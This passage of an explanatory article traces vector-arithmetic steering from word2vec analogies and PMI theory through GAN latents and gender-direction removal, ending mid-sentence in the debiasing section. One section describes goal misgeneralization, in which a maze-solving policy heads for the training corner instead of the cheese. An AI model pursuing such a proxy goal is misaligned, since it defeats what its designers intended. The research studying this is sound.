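# Steering neural networks by adding vectors: word embeddings, GAN latents and reinforcement-learning policies before language models

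## Background: representations, directions and what adding a vector does

Steering a neural network means changing a trained network's behaviour while it runs, by editing the numbers inside it and leaving its weights unchanged. The simplest way is to add a fixed vector, a list of numbers, at a chosen point in the network. This kind of arithmetic predates its use in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. In 2013, researchers solved word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors that represent words. A few years later, others made generated faces smile by adding a "smile vector", and in 2023 a group made a maze-solving program ignore its goal, a piece of cheese, by subtracting a "cheese vector". *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models and cited the word and image work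 as forerunners.

### Layers, activations and latent spaces

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a second list called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activation, and they can be treated as a single vector. If an image classifier has a layer of 512 numbers, a photograph of a dog gives one point in a 512-dimensional space and a photograph of a truck gives another.

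An embedding is a learned vector that represents an item. In the simplest case, embeddings are stored in a table with one row of numbers for each word in a vocabulary, and the vector for "king" is that word's row. A latent space is the space of vectors that a generator takes as input or an encoder produces as output. For example, an encoder might turn a photograph of a face into 100 numbers, and nearby points in that 100-dimensional space would usually represent similar faces.

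A generator is a network that turns a latent vector into an image or text. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, the kind of generator that matters most for this history. A GAN's generator takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image. It trains against a second network, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved z along a straight line between two points, the generator's output changed gradually from one handwritten digit into another.

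A policy maps an observation to probabilities over actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy that receives a picture of a maze and returns a probability for each possible move. The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, and its activation about halfway through consists of 32,768 numbers.

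### The basic operation

To steer toward a property, researchers first collect inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, run the network on all of them, and record the activation h at one layer. The difference vector is

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it).

They then run the network on a new input as far as that layer, replace h with

h′ = h + αv,

and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The coefficient α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α moves it away from the property. Averaging is optional. Turner and colleagues took the difference between the activations for just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". A single pair is cheap, but it also carries over everything else that happens to differ between the two inputs.

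For example, suppose a generator draws houses, and one of its layers has only two numbers. Two houses with lit windows give the activations (5, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (4, 2). Two dark houses give (0, 0) and (2, 2), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the dark mean from the lit mean gives v = (3, 1). The later layers set the light in the windows to the first number, capped at 5, and the sharpness of the drawing to 6 minus the second number, with a minimum of 0. A new, dark house has the activation (1, 0).

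| α | Edited activation | Light | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (7, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | (19, 6) | 5 | 0 |

At α = 1 the windows light up and the picture becomes slightly blurrier. At α = 2 the windows are as bright as they will get, and larger coefficients only add blur, until at α = 6 no house is visible. The picture blurs because the lit houses in the sample also happened to be blurrier, so v mixes the two properties. This is an example of entanglement, where moving along the direction for one property also changes another.

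Real networks produce similar curves. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the coefficient in two language models and measured the preference for a target concept separately from the ability to write coherent, relevant text. Preference rose roughly in proportion to the coefficient and then flattened. The ability to write such text was highest near zero and declined on both sides.

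### Four places to add a vector

The arithmetic is the same wherever the vector goes. What differs is the computation that follows it.

After adding a vector to a word embedding, the only remaining step is to search the table for the row nearest to the result. No network runs on the sum, so the method only needs the table to have a regular geometry. When the vector is added to a generator's latent input, the whole network runs on the edited vector. The generator learned to make images from random vectors drawn from all over the latent space, so a moderately shifted z is often an ordinary input. Training gives no similar assurance for edits to a hidden layer in the middle of a network, because the later layers trained only on activations that the earlier layers compute from actual inputs.

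The fourth place to add a vector is the network's weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a network's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and called the difference a task vector. Adding this vector to the original weights makes the network better at the task, and subtracting it makes the network worse. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Using a random vector of the same size instead left the share at 4.8%.

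Changing weights is not steering in the strict sense, but Xu and colleagues point out that adding αv to a layer's output is the same as changing that layer's bias by αv. In practice, a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount and can be removed for the next input, whereas a change to the weight matrix shifts each activation by an amount that depends on the input.

Success in one of these places is therefore weak evidence of success in the others. Analogies that work in a table of word vectors don't show that a dozen further layers would respond sensibly to a sum of vectors. Within a single hidden layer, adding a vector in most directions has very little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, estimated how many directions the later layers of four language models were sensitive to for a given input. The median effective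 number was between 23 and 47, about 1% of the dimensions. A difference vector that lies mostly outside these directions can represent a property well but barely change the output.

### Reading a property and changing behaviour

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation, w·h + b, and predicts a property from it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. A direction that predicts a property well isn't necessarily good for changing it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that researchers train the probe after the network, on fixed activations and without reference to the network's own output. Suppose the house generator had a third number that recorded the season, and the later layers multiplied it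 by zero. A probe could predict the season perfectly, but editing that number wouldn't change the image.

The direction that best predicts a property is not always the one that best changes a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model into simpler components. Switching off the components closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as switching off components chosen by taking into account how active they were. Shafran and Geva compared difference vectors with probe directions fitted to the same data, and found that a step along the difference vector had 26% more capacity to alter the output than a step of the same length along the probe direction. When they confined the probes to directions that the later layers respond to, median steering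 performance improved by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and the probes lost only 3% of their accuracy.

For robot policies, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes three increasingly strong tests of a probe. The first is whether the probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The second is whether it still works, without retraining, after someone changes the things in the scene that determine the property it predicts. Passing both doesn't show that the policy uses the signal. The third test checks this by shifting the activation along the probe's direction and measuring whether the actions change to match.

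### Translation and projection

Adding αv is a translation: it moves every activation the same distance in the same direction. Projection removes a direction instead. With u as v rescaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (u·h)u,

which sets the component along v to zero whatever it was before.

In the house example, translation with α = 1 moves the average dark house from (1, 1) to (4, 2), the average lit house. Projection moves both averages to (−0.2, 0.6). Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the class averages are equal. They also derived the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, which is generally a slanted projection rather than the perpendicular one above.

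The right edit depends on the aim. To stop a hiring model from using gender, it makes sense to remove that information. People want a language model's output to be harmless, but *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) observes that removing the distinction between toxic and harmless text might well make the output more toxic. The paper proves that the smallest edit of this general linear kind that moves one group's average onto another's is a shift by the difference of the means. This gives a justification for the basic formula, although the paper's version edits only the inputs on the wrong side, while most steering adds the vector to every input.

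Removing one property's direction by projection also shrinks the direction of any other property that overlaps with it. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a direction of length 1 whose cosine with the removed direction is ρ keeps a length of √(1 − ρ²), so at ρ = 0.6 its length falls to 0.8.

### Why it is surprising that this works

If all the layers after the edit were linear, adding αv would change the output by the same amount for every input, in exact proportion to α. Real networks are nonlinear, so for a small step the change in output is roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of slopes of the remaining layers at h. Because J differs between inputs, the same vector won't necessarily have the same effect on all of them. Shafran and Geva found that the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

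A second difficulty is that adding a vector may produce an activation that no real input would, so the later layers receive something outside their training. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a version of this for language models. There are only countably many possible prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and under the paper's assumptions a steered activation almost surely matches none of them. The theorem covers only exact matches, not the distance to the nearest natural activation. But the paper's searches in three models also failed to find prompts whose activations came close.

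A steering vector can move a network's activation much further than a prompt normally does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined two cases selected for strong steering: turning present-tense verbs into past tense in one language model, and translating English into Spanish in another. They compared each steering vector with the change in activation when a proper prompt sets up the task. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. At that length they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of substituting the natural activations in all the remaining layers, but when scaled down to natural size they did almost nothing. Although there are only two cases, they show that a vector can work without recreating the state that a prompt produces.

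Adding a vector may cause problems partly because it moves activations in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight steering paths with curved paths fitted to the network's natural activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved paths changed the answers smoothly and in order, while the straight paths produced outputs far from those the model normally gives.

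### What a safety tool would have to do

To be useful for safety, the method has to change or help diagnose an unwanted behaviour and leave the network's other abilities intact. The maze policy studied by Mini and colleagues has such a behaviour. During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, and when it is placed elsewhere, the policy sometimes still navigates to the corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a network keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A good edit would redirect the policy to the cheese without making it worse at navigating mazes.

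Both the intended change and its effect on the model's other abilities need measuring, because the intended change is easy to achieve alone. As a comparison, Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 to get worse at predicting toxic text. This reduced toxic outputs to 0.0% but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Subtracting the task vector left some toxic output but raised perplexity only to 16.9.

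A vector that reliably suppresses a behaviour is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Using the vector to diagnose the behaviour's cause requires evidence that the network itself uses that direction, and the results of Shih and colleagues mean that successful steering doesn't prove this. Testers can also add a vector to bring out harmful behaviour, but the result of Mishra and colleagues means that such a test doesn't by itself show that a user who can only type prompts could get the same behaviour.

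## 2013–2020: Word analogies by vector arithmetic

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig answered questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting vectors. The vectors came from a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, predicts the next word, and stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary. The network learned these vectors only to improve its predictions, with no training on analogies.

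Their rule became known as the offset method. For the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", it computes

x = b + (a* − a)

and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to x. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the example x is king − man + woman, and the method returns "queen". The offset a* − a is a difference vector from a single pair of words, added with a coefficient of 1.

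### How word2vec learns its vectors

The same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google made such vectors much faster to train. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), they attributed most of the computation in earlier networks to the nonlinear hidden layer and removed it. One of their models learned from 783 million words in about three days, whereas a recurrent network had needed about eight weeks on one processor to learn from 320 million. The group released its code under the name word2vec.

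The code offers two models. CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word from the average. Skip-gram takes one word and predicts its neighbours, up to ten words away in the first paper's experiments. It trains more often on the nearer ones.

Most later theory concerns a version of skip-gram from the second word2vec paper, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Each word has two vectors, one (w) for when it is the centre word and one (c) for when it is a neighbour. For every real pair in the text, training increases

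log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·cₖ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c₁ to cₖ belong to k words drawn at random. If "crown" occurs near "king", training pushes the product of their vectors up and pushes the products of "king" with random words, perhaps "Tuesday", down. This is called negative sampling. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors.

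Very common words give little information about the words around them, so the group also discarded most of their occurrences. Its formula removes about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text. This made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words.

### Test questions and scores

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote 8,000 grammatical questions about adjectives, nouns and verbs. The first word2vec paper added a larger set. It has 10,675 syntactic questions of nine kinds, such as "great is to greater as tough is to what?", and 8,869 semantic questions of five kinds, which cover capitals (in two lists), currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female terms. The questions come from fairly short lists of word pairs; 68 cities and their states, for example, produced about 2,500 questions. Only the expected word counts as correct, so a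 synonym is an error.

Mikolov and colleagues compared four kinds of network, all trained on the same 320 million words and all using 640 numbers to represent each word. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Source of the vectors | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions | Earlier set of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
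| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 numbers per word, trained on six billion words of news, correctly answered 66% of the semantic questions and 65% of the syntactic ones. A random guess from such a large vocabulary would almost never be right. Many of the errors were near misses. For "copper is to Cu as uranium is to what?", the answer given was "plutonium", and for "Japan is to sushi as France is to what?", it was "tapas".

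The averages combine relations with very different accuracies. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the same questions on skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text, and found accuracies between 13% and 90%. Accuracy was high for capitals and comparatives, but low for currencies and for going from an adjective to its adverb.

When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten word pairs instead of using just one, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to a single pair, as it does in steering.

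The second paper extended the method to phrases, with questions such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", and reached 72% accuracy after training on 33 billion words. Plain addition also worked, with "Volga River" among the closest entries to Russian + river. Mikolov and colleagues explained this from the training objective. The entries of a word vector relate to the logarithms of the probabilities of nearby words, so adding two vectors roughly multiplies the two sets of probabilities, and only words likely to appear near both "Russian" and "river" keep a high value.

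The second paper notes that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also improved at analogies as their training data grew. This suggests that the arithmetic does not depend on the simplicity of skip-gram, which has no nonlinear hidden layer.

### From counts to vectors

The offset method needs king − queen and man − woman to be nearly the same vector. To see why they might be, it helps to start from counts. Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Ice" is the word in 1,000 of them, "cold" is the neighbour in 2,000, and both occur in 40. If the two were unrelated, about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs would contain both. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual frequency and the chance frequency:

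PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))].

The PMI of "ice" and "cold" is log 20, or about 3.0. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than chance would predict have a negative PMI.

Researchers had used tables of PMI values to compare words long before word2vec. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling approximates such a table without ever computing it. Write x for the product w·c. Over the whole text, a pair of words adds

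(actual count) × log σ(x) + k × (chance count) × log σ(−x)

to the training objective. Setting the slope to zero gives e^x = actual count / (k × chance count), and therefore

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

With k = 5, the product for "ice" and "cold" should be log 4, about 1.4. The products can all match their targets exactly only if the vectors are long enough for each product to vary independently. A few hundred numbers per word are far too few for that, so the products only approximate their targets, and training gives more weight to accuracy on frequent pairs.

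Now take the full row of PMI values for "king", one for each word in the vocabulary, and subtract the row for "queen". The overall frequency of each neighbour c cancels, which leaves

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)],

where p(c | king) is the probability of finding c near "king". Suppose "he" makes up 3% of the words near "king" and 1% of those near "queen", and 6% of the words near "man" and 2% of those near "woman". Both ratios are 3. For a neutral word such as "food", both should be about 1. If the ratios match for every neighbour, the two differences between rows are identical, and the analogy holds exactly in the table of PMI values.

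This still doesn't explain why the ratios in real text would match, or how the pattern persists when training compresses tens of thousands of PMI values per word into a few hundred numbers.

### Why compression does not destroy the pattern

Compressing PMI values into short vectors introduces errors that could easily make the analogy method fail. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) found an average error of 17% when they fitted such vectors in *RAND-WALK*. Solving an analogy involves six inner products of these vectors, and the gap between the best answer and the runner-up is typically smaller than the error.

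Arora and colleagues base their explanation on a simple model of text generation, in which a "discourse vector" represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. At each step, the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of its vector and the discourse vector. They also assume that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and derive that the inner product of two word vectors, divided by the number of dimensions, is approximately the PMI of the two words.

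The even spread also reduces the noise. The offset king − queen has to satisfy one equation for each word in the vocabulary. For example, its product with the vector for "he" should give the log ratio for "he". Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 68,430 words, so a vector of 300 numbers would have to satisfy that many equations, and the errors in individual equations largely average out. They prove that, up to a constant, the relative error shrinks by a factor of √(d/n) for d dimensions and n words, which here is about 1/15. This gives a reason why short vectors do better at analogies than the long rows of PMI values. The usual reason, that smaller models generalize better, doesn't apply, because nothing in the training refers to analogies.

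They also measured how well the offsets within each of the 14 relations agree, by finding the single direction that best fits them and computing each offset's cosine with it. The average cosine was 0.51, ranging from 0.35 to 0.72 across relations. Some agreement is inevitable because the direction is fitted to the same pairs. For example, 20 offsets at right angles to one another would each have a cosine of 0.22 with their average. The measured average is well above that, so the shared direction looks real, but only about a quarter of a typical offset's squared length lies along it, and the rest is specific to the pair.

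Replacing the offset between a question's example words with a direction estimated from several similar pairs improved the answers. When Arora and colleagues found these pairs by grouping the test questions themselves, accuracy for their vectors rose from 71% to 79%. They call this cheating because it exploits the repetition in the test set. A version that instead searches for similar pairs among the neighbours of the question's words gained two to four percentage points at its best setting, depending on the set of vectors.

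### Analogies as paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object to this account's assumptions that word vectors are distributed in a particular way and that a word has the same vector as a centre word and as a neighbour. If the two vectors were equal, the table of PMI values could not have negative eigenvalues, but tables from real text do.

Their own account does not rely on a theory of topics. They say that a word paraphrases a set of words if the same neighbours occur around it as around the whole set together. For example, "king" paraphrases {man, royal} if the text near "king" resembles the text around "man" and "royal" where they appear side by side. They prove that the PMI row of a word equals the sum of the rows of any set of words, plus explicit error terms. One term measures how bad the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far the words in the set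 depend on each other, for example by occurring together more often than chance.

For the royal analogy, the sets to compare are {man, queen} and {woman, king}. If the same neighbours surround both, then

queen ≈ king − man + woman,

apart from the dependence errors. These now come in opposite pairs, so they cancel if "man" and "queen" depend on each other about as much as "woman" and "king" do. A plain sum such as man + royal has no such opposite terms. The constant log k behaves similarly. It cancels in an analogy, which has one more vector with a plus sign than with a minus sign, but leaves an error when two vectors are added to approximate one. So the account explains both of the 2013 observations, and it predicts that addition is the less reliable of the two.

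The proof covers full rows of PMI values. Allen and Hospedales assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compressing these rows into word vectors roughly preserves their sums. Arora and colleagues had tried to explain this step. Allen and Hospedales also define an analogy as a shared set of paraphrases, so the theorem shows exactly what must be true of the text for the arithmetic to work, but not why text would have that property.

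### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a reason why vector arithmetic can solve word analogies. In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear near it. The ratio of how often two words co-occur to how often they would by chance is the product of one factor per attribute. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

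The smallest example has four words and two attributes, royalty with strength 0.64 and gender with strength 0.36. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur (1 + 0.64) × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.05 times as often as they would by chance. "Man" and "queen" differ on both, which gives (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.23. Factoring the table of these ratios gives each word four numbers, listed here from most to least important.

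| | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.48 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.44 |

With only the first two numbers, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, so the question has no unique answer. With three, king − man + woman is exactly "queen". Including the fourth makes the analogy fail, because that number is a product of two attributes and isn't additive. The word nearest to king − man + woman is then "king".

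Taking logarithms, as PMI does, removes this problem. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each attribute makes a separate contribution and the royalty × gender column disappears. In the model, analogies are then exact for any strengths. Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Vectors built from logarithms answered more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

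When the group set the co-occurrences of all pairs like "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress" to zero in the Wikipedia counts, accuracy on the affected relation barely fell. The model also explains this result. With 12 attributes it has 4,096 words, so the deletion changes only one of the 4,096 values in each row. The gender direction depends on how "king" and "queen" each relate to all the other words.

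Korchinski and colleagues reject Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are spread evenly, because it would make all the important directions equally strong, and in real text their strengths vary widely. Their own model is also a simplification, since it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and assumes that attributes act independently. If offsets are parallel because of that independence, they should not be parallel where it doesn't hold. For example, a currency hardly differs from its country by one attribute that acts the same way for every country, and the offset method does badly on currencies.

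### What happens when the input words can be answers

The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, a rule that both word2vec papers mention briefly. When Linzen removed this rule, the method almost always failed. The word nearest to b + (a* − a) was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. For the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?", the unrestricted method would therefore usually return "king".

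A right answer under the rule may then show only that the correct word lies close to b. To measure this, Linzen kept the rule and scored baselines that ignore part of the question. One ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of b. On the main set of vectors, the offset method averaged 60% across relations and this baseline about 24%. Another baseline, which ignores only a and returns the word nearest to a* + b, scored about 31%. The offset method did better than both in every relation, but sometimes not by much. Because a noun's plural is close to its singular, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time for plurals, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there is better evidence of a consistent offset.

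Linzen's comparison of three sets of vectors shows that the total score can be misleading, because the set with the lowest accuracy contained the most evidence of consistent offsets. That set, trained with a context of two words on each side, scored 53% and beat its nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points. The set trained with ten words on each side scored 58% but beat its baseline by only 33 points.

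He also reversed the questions, for example from "Chicago is to Illinois" to "Illinois is to Chicago". Reversal only changes the sign of the offset, so if the offset is consistent, accuracy shouldn't depend on the order. On average, it fell by 11 points. For cities and states it dropped from 69% to 17%, which is understandable, since many cities share a state. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known countries and their capitals, which pair one to one. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated (r = 0.72) with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which doesn't use the offset.

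### How parallel the offsets are

These tests show that the score is a poor measure of consistent offsets. They don't show that the offsets are inconsistent. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions. Apart from a scaling factor, the similarity between the sum and the correct answer b* is made up of three products:

b·b* + (a* − a)·(b* − b) + (a* − a)·b.

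The middle term compares the two offsets, which is what the test is meant to measure. The first term reflects only how similar b and b* already are. On 40 relations of 50 pairs each, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the first term was by far the largest. The middle term was positive for every relation but usually small.

They also worked out when the method would return b itself. For vectors of length 1, the correct answer, b*, beats b only if the dot product of the two offsets is greater than 1 minus the cosine between b and b*. If the offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, which means they point within 60 degrees of each other. Arora and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51, but that was between an offset and the shared direction. Two offsets that each have a cosine of 0.51 with that direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine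 of only about 0.26 with each other. So the pairs in a relation can share a direction even when the offset of one pair is too noisy to predict the missing word in another.

Fournier and colleagues found that offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that adding one to b moved it away from every word in the vocabulary. The search returns b because the sum lands in an empty region where b is still the nearest word, not because the offset is too short to move b far.

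Offsets can also look parallel without being tied to the right pairs. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, an arrow from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as one from China to Paris. Such vectors separate countries from capitals without matching each country to its capital. To test for this, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and checked whether true offsets were more parallel to each other than shuffled ones. Their score is 0.5 if true and shuffled offsets can't be told apart and 1 if they separate perfectly. Several widely used sets of word vectors showed consistent pairing on these relations, although part of their success on ordinary analogy tests may come from the separation between regions.

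### Rotation as an alternative

Even where arithmetic works, adding a vector may not be the best way to describe a relation. In *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019), Ethayarajh looked for a matrix that turns the vector for "king" into roughly the vector for "queen", and "man" into roughly "woman". He first allowed only rotations and reflections, which don't change a vector's length. These solved analogies almost as accurately as vector arithmetic. Unrestricted matrices were more accurate than both.

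A rotation can move different points in different directions. Turning the plane by 90 degrees takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so the first point moves by (−1, 1) and the second by (−1, −1), at right angles to each other. A relation can therefore be present in the vectors even if its offsets are inconsistent. But a matrix for vectors of 300 numbers has 90,000 entries, so it can fit far more patterns than a single offset can, and its higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the space is organized that way. An offset has the practical advantage that one pair of words is enough to compute it.

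### Retrieval from a table

Vector arithmetic works less well in general than in the famous example. The offsets between word pairs are similar enough to be useful for some relations, such as adjectives and their superlatives, particularly when averaged over several pairs, but mostly not for others, such as countries and their currencies. Any common direction reflects the statistics of the training text, which is also how word vectors acquire stereotypes about men and women. The arithmetic still appealed to researchers in other fields, some of whom later tried to add and subtract whole tasks in the same way.

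None of these experiments changed what a network does, since the last step only searched the table of word vectors. That search tolerates errors because it returns a valid word even when the sum is inaccurate or lands in an empty region. A running network has no such search to correct the sum. It also has no equivalent of the rule that excludes input words as answers. Without that rule, the search can return the starting word, b, as if nothing had been added. Similarly, a network can carry on unchanged after a vector is added.

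## 2016–2020: Removing a gender direction from word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec vectors trained on Google News to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" The arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" gave "homemaker". This example alone is weak evidence, because the usual rule for solving analogies excluded "computer programmer" as an answer. But the same pattern appeared when they ranked occupations along the direction she − he, with "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. The positions correlated (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

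The group worried about how other systems would use such vectors. For example, a search engine might use them to rank two students' web pages that differ only in the names John and Mary. Computer science terms lie closer to male names, so a search for a computer science student could put John's page first. The group proposed removing a gender direction from the vectors, seven years before researchers subtracted a cheese vector from a maze-solving policy.

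### Finding and removing the direction

A single difference such as woman − man is a noisy measure of gender, partly because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she/he, her/his and Mary/John, and computed the first principal component of their differences, the direction g (with length 1) that explains the most variation among them. It explained most of the variation, far more than the first component of ten random vectors would.

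Some words should keep their gender, so the group listed 218 that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and trained a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries. They treated the rest as neutral. In 2015, Schmidt had independently proposed removing several gender directions, one for each pair, to take gender out of the embedding altogether.

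For each neutral word w, the edit removes the component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / |w − (w·g)g|.

In two dimensions, let the gender direction be g = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "nurse" be (0.96, 0.28). The component of "nurse" along g is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8g, which is (0.48, 0.64), leaves (0.48, −0.36). This vector has length 0.6, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). The rescaled vector's dot product with g is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

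A neutral word may still be closer to one member of a gendered pair, because the two members differ in other ways too. "Babysit", for instance, is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". A second step, called equalizing, replaces the two words of each pair with

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g,

where ν is the average of the two vectors with its component along g removed. The pair now differs only along g, where neutral words are zero, so every neutral word is equally similar to both. The price is that equalizing also deletes legitimate differences. "Grandfather" is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" isn't.

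### Ratings before and after

To measure stereotypes, the group searched for word pairs whose vector difference was most nearly parallel to she − he, and had ten American crowd workers judge each of the top 150. At least half the workers called 29 pairs (19%) stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. After the edit, the share of stereotyped pairs fell to 6%, while the number of pairs workers considered appropriate stayed about the same. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

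Removing the gender direction barely changed performance on ordinary benchmarks. Scores on two tests that compare word similarities with human judgements went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on the grammatical analogies of Mikolov, Yih and Zweig stayed at 57.0.

The benchmarks are good evidence that the edit did little damage. The fall in stereotyped pairs is weaker evidence that it worked, because the test scores pairs along almost the same direction that the edit removes. Once she − he points along the gender direction g and neutral words have no component there, two neutral words can't form a high-scoring pair, even if the rest of their vectors still encode stereotypes.

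### What the projection left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the edited vectors without using g. They took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups by distance alone. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% on either test. Finally, they measured how strongly a profession's original bias correlated with the number of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

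| Test | Original vectors | Edited vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Another method trains new vectors with gender concentrated in the last number, then drops that number. It did no better overall. Clusters of its vectors matched gender 85.6% of the time, and the classifier reached 96.53% accuracy.

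The reason is visible in the formula for similarity. The product of two word vectors is

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + (the product of everything else),

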